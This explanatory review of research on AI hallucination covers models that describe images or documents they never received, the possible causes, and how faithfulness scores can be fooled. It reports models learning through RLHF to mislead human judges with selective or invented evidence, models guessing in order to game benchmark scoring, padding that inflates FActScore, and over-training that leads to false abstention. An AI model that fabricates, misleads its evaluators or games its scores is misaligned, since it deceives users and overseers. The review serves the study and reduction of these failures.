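This test shows what Gemini-3-Pro invented, but it is weak evidence of how often a patient would receive such an answer. The researchers tested only one model, and every prompt said that one image was attached. Every prompt also asked for a diagnosis, which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. The result is still worrying for medical software because a failed upload could produce a prompt much like these.

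#### Right answers without the image

A mirage can also lead to a correct answer. Asadi and colleagues measured how much of a model's benchmark performance survives when the images are gone:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

Four models were tested on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without seeing the images or videos. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

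Some of this is luck. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them. That gives a mirage score of about 71%, but random guessing would answer about 20% of the questions correctly.

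The paper's numbers also vary more than the average suggests. Its counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA give an accuracy of 32% without images and 68.8% with them, for a mirage score of only 47%. This conflicts with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark tested, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The counts come from a later part of the study and may reflect a separate run.

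A further experiment gives stronger evidence that many answers can be worked out from the questions alone. The researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model tested and beat the average radiologist by more than ten percentage points. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options, because it had nothing else to learn from.

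Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. When they did this for three models, only about a quarter of the questions remained in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. However, the method also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models each guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions. The researchers removed 77%, so luck can't explain all the removals, but the low scores on the remaining questions understate how much the models use images.

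#### Mirage and guessing

Asadi and colleagues tested whether a model in this situation is simply guessing by giving GPT-5.1 the same questions in two ways. In the first, they left out the image without comment. In the second, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower in most categories when the model was asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, the model scored higher in 23 of the 30 subjects when the image was left out without comment, higher in five when it was asked to guess, and the same in two.

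The researchers infer that when the model behaves as though an image is present, it draws on patterns in the questions that it does not use when openly guessing. They acknowledge that they did not examine the mechanism directly. The experiment covered only one model, and the guessing version also asked the model to give a reason for each choice, which could have affected the answers.

To find questions that can be answered without an image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. If models do better when they aren't told this, the check will overlook some of those questions. It also can't show whether the model would have noticed the missing image by itself.

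#### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues argue that mirages should be a separate category from hallucinations. In their account, a model that hallucinates adds unsupported details to a task it has otherwise understood, such as a made-up reference in an essay. In a mirage, the model is wrong about the task itself, because it treats an absent image as present and bases the rest of the conversation on it. They add that a mirage need not contain anything false. A model might correctly say that an X-ray shows a fracture, and explain its reasoning well, without having received the X-ray.

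The distinction is useful for testing because a missing-input test will detect a correct diagnosis for a scan the model never received, which a benchmark that counts wrong answers will miss. It is a less convincing reason to stop calling mirages hallucinations. Ji and colleagues' definition already includes content that is unfaithful to the source, whether or not it is true, and a description of an absent image has no source to be faithful to. OpenAI calls much the same behaviour deception, and Anthropic calls it input hallucination. These two groups and the one that calls it a mirage also score it differently, so their percentages should not go into a single ranking.

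### When the documents do arrive

Models also invent content when they have all the information they need. In the TikTok study by Hagar and colleagues, 30% of all answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents it uses.

The researchers asked five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They put each question to the tools with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so it gave ten answers and the other tools gave 15 each. The results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the percentages are unaffected because four out of ten and six out of 15 are both 40%.

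NotebookLM gave two faulty answers out of 15 and Gemini gave six, but chance could explain the gap. If the two tools were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in five. Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM's citations keep its answers closer to the documents. That is plausible, but the tools also differ in their underlying models and in how they select text. The researchers describe their findings as directional, not as precise error rates.

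The errors tended to occur together, with an average of four per faulty answer from Gemini, three from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT. The annotator rated half of the errors as moderate, meaning false but believable, and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the document it cited. Several answers contained made-up quotations, but most errors were unsupported interpretations, such as presenting the senator's opinion as fact.

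These partially grounded hallucinations differ from the Hartwell summary. The names, dates and events are mostly correct and come from the documents, but the interpretation of them is invented, so a reader who checks only names and numbers will find nothing wrong.

#### Finding facts and resisting fabrication

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) uses a much larger test to measure separately how well models find facts that are in the documents and how well they avoid inventing facts that are not. It covers 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

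Roig's RIKER method starts with a database of invented facts. A program uses fixed templates to turn these into documents, then generates questions. Every fact is already in the database, so the program can mark the answers without a person or another AI model. The documents are also new, so no model could have memorised them in training.

Some questions ask for a fact stated in a single document, and the share answered correctly measures how well a model finds facts. Others have no answer because they ask about someone or something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions for which the model makes up an answer.

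The questions about omitted details are especially relevant to partially grounded hallucinations. If the Hartwell minutes had loaded in full but had not mentioned the next meeting, an answer that gave a date for it would combine an invented detail with a real document and a real board. Roig reports one fabrication rate for both types of unanswerable question, so the rate for omitted details alone is unknown.

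Given about 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word), the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. Most other strong models had rates between 5% and 7%, and the median rate was about 25%. These are best-case figures, because Roig used the settings that gave each model its lowest rate.

The table below shows six of the models with the same amount of text, each at the settings that gave its best overall accuracy.

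| Model | Facts found correctly | Unanswerable questions given a made-up answer |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 96.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 22.4% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47.4% | 79.5% |

The first three models are almost equally good at finding facts, but Llama 4 Maverick fabricated about 15 times as often as GLM 4.5. Llama 3.1 70B found more facts than the smaller Qwen3 14B but also fabricated more than twice as often. Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are distinct abilities. They are still related, since the weakest models in the study tend to do badly at both.

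Users often test a tool by asking about something they know is in a document. Llama 3.1 70B would pass that test nine times out of ten, but it would also make up an answer to about half of the questions whose answers were not in the documents.

Models usually fabricated more when given longer documents. Roig tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and none had a fabrication rate below 10%. GLM 4.6 changed the most, with its lowest rate rising from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000. The lowest rate for Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B rose only from 7% to 10%. A few of the weaker models fabricated less with longer documents, but most of them also became less accurate overall.

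Developers often try to reduce fabrication by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Roig found little evidence that this works, and found that the choice of model affected the fabrication rate far more. A temperature of zero gave the lowest rate in 42 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and a higher setting was better in the other 48.

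Even in a study this large, the general pattern is more reliable than the exact rate for any one model. In Roig's earlier and smaller RIKER study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 40.9% of unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens, compared with about 7% in the later study. GLM 4.5 had a rate of zero in the earlier study. Other results were more consistent. The earlier study also found a steep rise for GLM 4.6, from 10.2% to 78.6%, and another case in which a model was good at finding facts but worse at avoiding fabrication. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 found 88.3% of the facts but fabricated answers to 30.4% of the unanswerable questions.

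### How much of each false answer is true

OpenAI, Anthropic, and Asadi and colleagues each count whole answers, so none of these rates measures the share of true fragments in a false answer. In Anthropic's missing-context test, the Hartwell summary would count as one hallucination. A summary in which all ten claims were invented would also count as one, although a user could reject it much more easily.

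The studies of documents come only slightly closer to measuring how often models mix true and false details. Hagar and colleagues counted the errors in each faulty answer but did not report how many correct statements it also contained. Roig's questions mostly ask for a single fact, which leaves little room for an answer to be partly true. Ansari's research on references, described in the previous section, examines answers part by part, but its sample contained only references already known to be fabricated. Nobody knows how well the result applies to summaries or descriptions of images.

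Researchers could measure the mixture of true and false details with existing tests by splitting each false answer into atomic claims and reporting the proportion that the prompt supports. That proportion would depend heavily on the prompt. A Phantom-0 question such as "What is the license plate number shown?" contains almost nothing for a model to repeat, while the Hartwell filename and request supplied six correct details. Tests with short questions that contain few details may therefore produce false answers that are easier to recognise than the ones people get about their own files.

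Two models with the same hallucination rate could differ in how misleading their false answers are. One might repeat only the title of a missing report, while the other might also include the date, the department and the user's role. A fall in the rate shows that false answers have become less common, but without a count of the true details in them, it doesn't show whether the remaining ones are easier or harder to spot.

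## Why does a model fill the gap instead of reporting it?

When a file fails to load, models often write a full answer instead of saying that the text is missing. There are four main explanations for this. The model's training may have included no examples of missing inputs. A familiar name may suppress an internal tendency to decline. Developers may score models in a way that rewards guessing. Or the software around the model may give no sign that anything went wrong.

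### Training data without missing images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to the way image models learn. During training, a model receives an image and a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is almost zero when that probability is near 1 and becomes very large as it approaches 0.

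Their argument starts with the cost of ignoring the image. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. H(A|Q) is the entropy of the answer given the question, meaning the average uncertainty left for someone who has only the question. H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty left for someone who also has the image. The best possible model that uses images has an average loss of H(A|Q,V), and the best possible model that ignores them has an average loss of H(A|Q). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

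I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

When images add little information about the answer beyond what the question already provides, a model can ignore them all and still have almost the lowest possible loss.

Suppose a made-up training set contains 100 chest X-rays, each with the question "Which side is the heart on?" The answer is "left" for 99 of them and "right" for one. The image always settles the matter, so H(A|Q,V) is zero. A model that ignores the images does best by giving "left" a probability of 0.99 and "right" a probability of 0.01. Its average loss, in bits, is

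0.99 × −log₂(0.99) + 0.01 × −log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08

Learning to read the X-rays would save this model only 0.08 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were split evenly between left and right.

Real questions vary widely in how much they depend on the image. At least one of five models that Ahmed and colleagues tried could answer 46.1% of their questions without the image. But across ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. In the subjects where the image helped most, a model that ignored images would do badly in training, so a small penalty for ignoring them can't explain mirages there.

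The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that cost. The training data pair each question with the image it is about, so the loss never reflects what the model does when the image is absent. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it had one of the images that usually come with such a question:

p(a|q,∅) = Σ p(a|q,v) × p̂(v|q), summed over all images v

Here p(a|q,∅) is the probability of answer a to question q when there is no image, and p(a|q,v) is its probability when the model receives image v. The last term, p̂(v|q), is how likely image v is for that question, judging by the training data. Statisticians call this kind of filling-in imputation.

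Suppose 70% of the images that come with the question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" show a broken rib, 20% a broken collarbone and 10% no fracture. If the model reads such images perfectly, it will answer "rib" with a probability of 0.7 when there is no image. It will never answer that the image is missing, because that is not the right answer for any of those images.

The formula may also explain why the invented content in a partially grounded hallucination fits the true fragments. The likely images depend on the question, so they match the details in it. The Hartwell assistant would likewise answer as if it had the most likely minutes for a Hartwell board meeting on 12 March 2026, and such minutes often include a budget and a vote. Ahmed and colleagues add that people collect medical images because the images show something noteworthy, which would explain why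 Gemini-3-Pro's invented diagnoses tended towards disease.

However, the filling-in step is an assumption. The mathematics shows that ordinary training doesn't determine how the model behaves when an image is missing, but it doesn't show that the model will fill the gap.

#### Missing text

Only part of this argument applies to documents. A model can infer very little from a filename about what a board decided, so a model that ignored the documents in its training data would have a high loss on most summaries. The training penalty for ignoring the input is therefore a poor explanation for the Hartwell answer.

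The argument about untrained situations applies better here. If the training data nearly always include the document with the request, training again doesn't determine what the model does when the document is missing. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that extracts data from medical studies, describes a similar problem. Models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials reportedly made up the details such a trial would have when they were given other kinds of study.

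Text data are probably less one-sided than image data, though. Emails and chat logs contain plenty of messages pointing out a forgotten attachment, and OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with content removed.

#### Adding the missing cases

Ahmed and colleagues tested their account with a two-stage training method called TIDE. In the first stage, the part of the model that passes image information to the language model learns to pick the correct image out of five for each question. In the second, the model trains on each question with four inputs: the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. The model is trained to decline to answer when given any of the last three.

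The researchers applied the method to ten models in 15 training runs and tested each trained model on 1,000 new questions. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The true rates are probably lower, because the AI judge that scored the answers was too strict. People who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts.

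The training that reduced mirages also increased false abstention, which means declining a question even though the correct image is there. Over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false abstention rate rose from 2.6% before training to between 3.5% and 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages also had the most false abstentions. A run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of the questions with correct images.

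Most of the remaining mirages occurred with wrong images of the same kind. In the four Qwen runs, the average mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% for images from another field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong images of the same kind. A model can reject a black image without considering the question, but another patient's X-ray looks suitable until the model checks its details against the question. By analogy, an assistant would notice an empty file more easily than the minutes of a different Hartwell meeting.

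Ahmed and colleagues retrained the Qwen model's second stage with different sets of training examples to find out which examples mattered. The table gives the mirage rate for each kind of invalid image in a separate set of 500 questions, along with the false abstention rate.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, other field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
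| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct images and general refusals | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of input | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Extra training on correct images alone made the model answer almost everything. The added examples contained no false statements and never rewarded the model for describing an absent image, so this result supports the claim that one-sided training data cause the problem. The general refusal examples taught the model to decline unanswerable text questions when the image was correct, but didn't teach it to notice when the image was wrong or black.

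The training also transferred unevenly. When the researchers left out one subject area, the mirage rate in that area averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% with training on all ten areas. But a model that had learned to decline only black images still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong images. Training on one type of failure may therefore do little for another, such as a document that breaks off halfway.

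These results suggest that the missing cases matter, but they are weaker evidence that the model imagines a likely image, because a model that filled the gap in some other way would also improve if it were trained to decline. The first stage of TIDE alone raised the Qwen model's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, so learning to match images with questions is not enough to make a model decline. A black image is also only a stand-in for a missing one, because the model still receives a picture it can describe.

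### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of invented answers inside Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One component was active almost only for known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

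The researchers then changed the activity of these components while the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the activity of the "unknown" component made the model refuse almost every question, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the model so that nothing could activate the component greatly reduced refusals.

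Raising the "known" component had a much weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and the altered model made up an answer. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity can cause a refusal, but weaker evidence that a signal of familiarity can cause a model to make up an answer.

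Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, summarises it as a default refusal that the features for known entities suppress. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model answer as if it had information it lacked, or decline when it had the answer. They also found some evidence that the mechanism caused an error without their intervention. When asked to name a paper by a particular researcher, the model gave a false answer, apparently because the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model could not recall a paper.

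Recognising a name and recalling a correct fact about it are thus separate steps. The forum post reports a similar separation in Gemma 2 2B, which confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. Changing the model's recognition features still affects its Arabic answers, even though the fact it recalls is wrong. A model should then be most likely to invent a detail when it recognises the subject but lacks that detail. This fits the references Linardon and colleagues examined, most of which named real publications but often gave the wrong DOI.

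These experiments tested recall of facts and used no files, so extending their findings from familiar names to familiar filenames is an inference. The famous name in "Apple_Annual_Report_2025.pdf" might suppress a refusal in the same way. But Hartwell and Priya Shah should be unfamiliar to any model, so on this account the assistant should have declined. Perhaps it didn't because "board minutes" are a familiar kind of document. It is equally possible that a request to summarise an attachment doesn't involve this mechanism at all.

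### Guessing scores better than abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a pretrained model's rate of invented answers should be at least about as high as the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The decisions in private minutes appear nowhere in the data, although the usual wording of minutes appears many times.

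Later training could teach the model to report missing information, but most tests discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always does at least as well as abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns about 0.003 points on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the sums. Suppose that developers want a model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. For a threshold t, the penalty that achieves this is t/(1 − t), which is 3 points when t is 0.75:

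- With an 80% chance of being right, an answer earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer.
- With a 60% chance, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI model mark answers out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. The Hartwell summary could therefore score higher than an admission that the file was empty. Its six true fragments might raise its score by making it look like a fair attempt.

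The *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show how much the choice of score matters. The last column of the table below shows the effect of subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
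| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The researchers then changed the instructions to say that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of the questions unanswered, and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. One sentence about scoring removed nearly all of its earlier abstentions, so they were not a fixed limit on what it could attempt.

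Scoring only accuracy can also discourage developers from adopting a fix. In another experiment, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions when errors carried a one-point penalty.

This account explains some missing-input failures better than others. Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions about images, where models kept most of their accuracy without the images. It adds almost nothing to a score when the question is what budget a private board approved, because a correct guess is so unlikely. Even where tests reward guessing, that doesn't prove that a particular model fills gaps because of them. OpenAI's missing-chart results do fit the account, since the failure rate fell after the company began rewarding models for admitting such gaps.

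### Training on people's approval

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters miss an error, the training can reward it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

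The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of the wrong answers. For the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models also made up evidence before the training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards they argued more consistently, with believable statistics and passages chosen selectively from the story.

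However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found a serious flaw in the experiment's code. The training program had cut the stories down to a few hundred words, and in about 86% to 88% of the examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not check whether they were correct.

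Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training no longer increased the reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. So the cuts explain why the model learned so little, but not all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human judges.

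The flaw weakens the study as evidence about normal RLHF but makes it more relevant to partially grounded hallucinations. Wen and colleagues in effect trained a model to answer questions about texts that were mostly missing, and rewarded it using the verdicts of a judge that had not seen the texts either. The model could only guess the answer, so it learned to defend its guesses. A user who asks for a summary because they haven't read the document is in a similar position to that judge.

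### No sign that anything failed

A simpler explanation is that the model may have no indication that its input is incomplete. The program that shortened the stories cut each one at a fixed length, and what remained still looked like a story with a question about it.

When an attachment fails, software can add a plain message to the model's input, such as "The text of this file could not be read." It can also add nothing, which leaves the model with a filename and a request. Or it can wrongly imply that the attachment worked, as the line "Number of attachments: 1" did in Asadi and colleagues' experiment.

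When an upload fails and the software adds nothing to the input, the model has to infer the failure from the missing text, but text can also be missing when nothing has gone wrong. Some applications put a document's text in the input, while others expect the model to open the file with a tool. In a long conversation, the software may have removed the text to save space after an earlier answer used it. A model that works in many applications therefore has no fixed rule for telling a failed upload from a normal one.

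On this account, the most useful repair is a small change to the software that loads the file. That program can check whether it extracted any text, so it usually has the information the model lacks. It could put the result of that check where the text would have appeared. The research on failing tools described earlier supports this, since agents made up far less after a message denying access than after misleading partial content.

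Models respond differently to the same input, so a missing signal can't be the whole explanation. On OpenAI's questions with missing charts, o3 failed far more often than gpt-5-thinking.

### Where the explanations conflict

The four explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different repairs.

| Explanation | What should reduce invented answers | Most direct evidence | Main weakness |
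|---|---|---|---|
| Training left out missing inputs | Training on absent and wrong inputs | Mirages fell in all 15 of Ahmed and colleagues' runs | The filling-in step is an assumption |
| Familiar names suppress refusal | A stronger internal signal of unfamiliarity | Raising one component made Gemma 2 2B refuse | The experiments did not involve files |
| Tests reward guessing | Penalties for wrong answers | A sentence about scoring changed how often GPT-5-mini abstained | The reward is tiny when a guess is almost sure to fail |
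| The model gets no failure signal | Clear error messages | Agents fabricated less after an explicit denial of access | Models differ when given the same input |

Researchers disagree most sharply about what a model does by default. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a model answers unless training has taught it to decline in that situation. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model declines unless something suppresses the refusal. Both can be right if the default refusal covers only the situations that the developer trained for. Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline questions it could not answer from memory, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training reused a recognition mechanism already in the base model. The effect of such training can be narrow. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with general refusals, the model learned to decline one kind of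 question but continued to describe black images.

That result also fits poorly with the incentive account. If models fill gaps mainly because abstaining earns no reward, rewarding abstention on some questions should make them more willing to abstain on others. Yet other results from the same study favour the incentive account. Without retraining, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 44.7% of invalid images under the normal instructions, 89.9% when told to answer directly and 7.0% when told to abstain if necessary. The last instruction also made it decline 38.0% of the questions with correct images. If training had left the model unable to react to a missing image, a sentence in the prompt should not have changed its behaviour this much.

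A model may therefore detect the problem and still answer. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model has an internal signal for whether a question can be answered, and that this signal is separate from its tendency to abstain. Similarly, the matching scores from the first stage of TIDE could be used to filter out many of the wrong images, but the model still answered questions about them. Both cases suggest that a failure signal helps only if training has also taught the model to act on it.

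An experiment with missing files could better separate the explanations. Researchers could send the same request with a famous or an invented company in the filename, with or without an error message, and with or without a stated penalty for wrong answers. If the famous name increased the number of invented summaries, that would support the recognition account. If the error message removed nearly all of them, fixing the software that loads the files would be most urgent.

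## Do faithfulness scores miss the mixture?

Developers must check thousands of answers to find out whether a repair has reduced invented ones, so they usually use a program that gives each answer a faithfulness score. Many of these programs give credit for true fragments. The Hartwell summary could score anything from 0 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, depending on what the program counts and which text it compares the summary with.

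### Word overlap and similarity

The oldest scores compare an answer with a reference, usually a good answer written by a person. ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. Suppose the real Hartwell minutes turn up and a colleague summarises them:

"The minutes record the meeting of the Hartwell board on 12 March 2026, which deputy chair Priya Shah missed. The board rejected a budget of $3.8 million by 6 votes to 3 and appointed a new company secretary. Its next meeting is on 21 May 2026."

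The assistant's summary shares 38 of its 46 words with the correct summary, an overlap of 0.83, although all four of its invented claims are false. The errors lower the overlap so little because each is only a word or two long. Two real summaries would differ more in their wording, but the wrong figures would still make up a small part of the difference. An honest reply such as "I could not read the text of this file" would share only "the" and "of" with the correct summary.

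Newer similarity scores such as BERTScore replace each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. This lets a paraphrase match the original, but it doesn't help much with the Hartwell errors, because different sums of money have similar embeddings when they fill the same place in a sentence. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) review such scores in *Can We Trust the Judges?* and conclude that the scores often fail to separate fluent hallucinations from true content. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which ROUGE sometimes rose as researchers added more errors to a summary.

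### Entailment models

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. Given a whole answer at once, it should return "no" if even one claim is invented. But developers have mostly trained these models on pairs of sentences, so scoring tools tend to work sentence by sentence. SummaC, a tool from 2022, compares every sentence in the answer with every sentence in the source, keeps the best match for each answer sentence, and averages the results.

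If the source is the filename and the request, a perfect entailment model would score the first Hartwell sentence 1 and the other two 0, for an average of 0.33. Splitting the first sentence into three shorter ones would raise the average to 0.60 without changing any facts. If the assistant had put an invented figure in the same sentence as the true details, a strict model would score the whole sentence 0, and the score wouldn't show which part was wrong.

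Real entailment models are less consistent than this. Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five leading automatic scores on 11 datasets in *Verify with Caution* and found that the scores often disagreed with one another and were biased against answers that heavily paraphrased the source. Language models usually copy true fragments word for word, so this bias would favour those fragments.

### Factual precision

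Factual precision avoids the problem of sentence length by counting atomic claims. The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people, and annotators split the biographies into atomic claims and looked for each claim in Wikipedia. The score of one answer is

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

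A system's FActScore is the average over only the questions it answers, so a system can raise its score by declining questions it would probably get wrong. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but developers still use the method.

Min and colleagues scored claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They also found that accuracy fell towards the end of a biography, perhaps because facts such as nationality and profession come first and are common in training data. The true fragments in the Hartwell summary also come at the start.

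The formula gives every claim equal weight. The filename or the request supports six of the ten claims in the Hartwell summary, so its factual precision is 0.60. Suppose the assistant adds that Hartwell has a board, that the board has a deputy chair, that the meeting was in March and that the minutes are in a PDF file. All four claims are supported, so the score rises to 10/14, or 0.71, even though the summary still contains the false budget and vote.

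One remedy is to give less weight to claims that the user could have written without opening the file. If each of those has a weight of 0.1 and each invented claim has a weight of 1, the original summary scores 0.6/4.6, or 0.13. A stricter remedy is to fail any answer that contains a major unsupported claim.

| Scoring rule | Original summary | With four more trivial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts equally | 0.60 | 0.71 |
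| Trivial claims count 0.1, invented claims count 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Any major unsupported claim fails the answer | 0 | 0 |

Padding still raises the score under the weighted rule, but the summary would need 60 trivial claims to get back to 0.60. Someone also has to choose the weights and decide which claims are trivial.

### What the scorer receives

The score of 0.60 also depends on the program checking the ten claims against the filename and the request. Checking the same claims against other material gives different results.

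| Material for checking | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| The file's empty text | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| The filename and the empty text | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| The filename, the request and the empty text | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| The real minutes | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Nothing except the answer | Unknown | Depends on the scorer's guesses |

Assuming the real minutes record Shah's position and absence, the answer gets the same score against them as it does against the filename and request. If the board had approved $4.2 million, that lucky guess would raise the score against the minutes to 0.70.

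This matters when a company tests its own software, because the testing program may fetch the document directly from storage even when the upload to the model failed. The score then measures whether the answer is right about the meeting, but not whether the model had any basis for it. To measure that, the test has to check the answer against exactly what the model received.

Some scorers receive only the answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes an automatic version of FActScore that asks a language model whether each claim is true. This can work for claims about a famous person, but for a private board meeting the model can judge only whether a claim is plausible, as a budget of $4.2 million would be.

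### Padding with obvious claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far padding can raise a FActScore. They trained two small models to write biographies consisting of obvious statements, such as that a footballer is a member of a squad, and, separately, to repeat easy facts in different words. They scored the results with and without CORE, a filter that removes uninformative and repeated claims before fact-checking.

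| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
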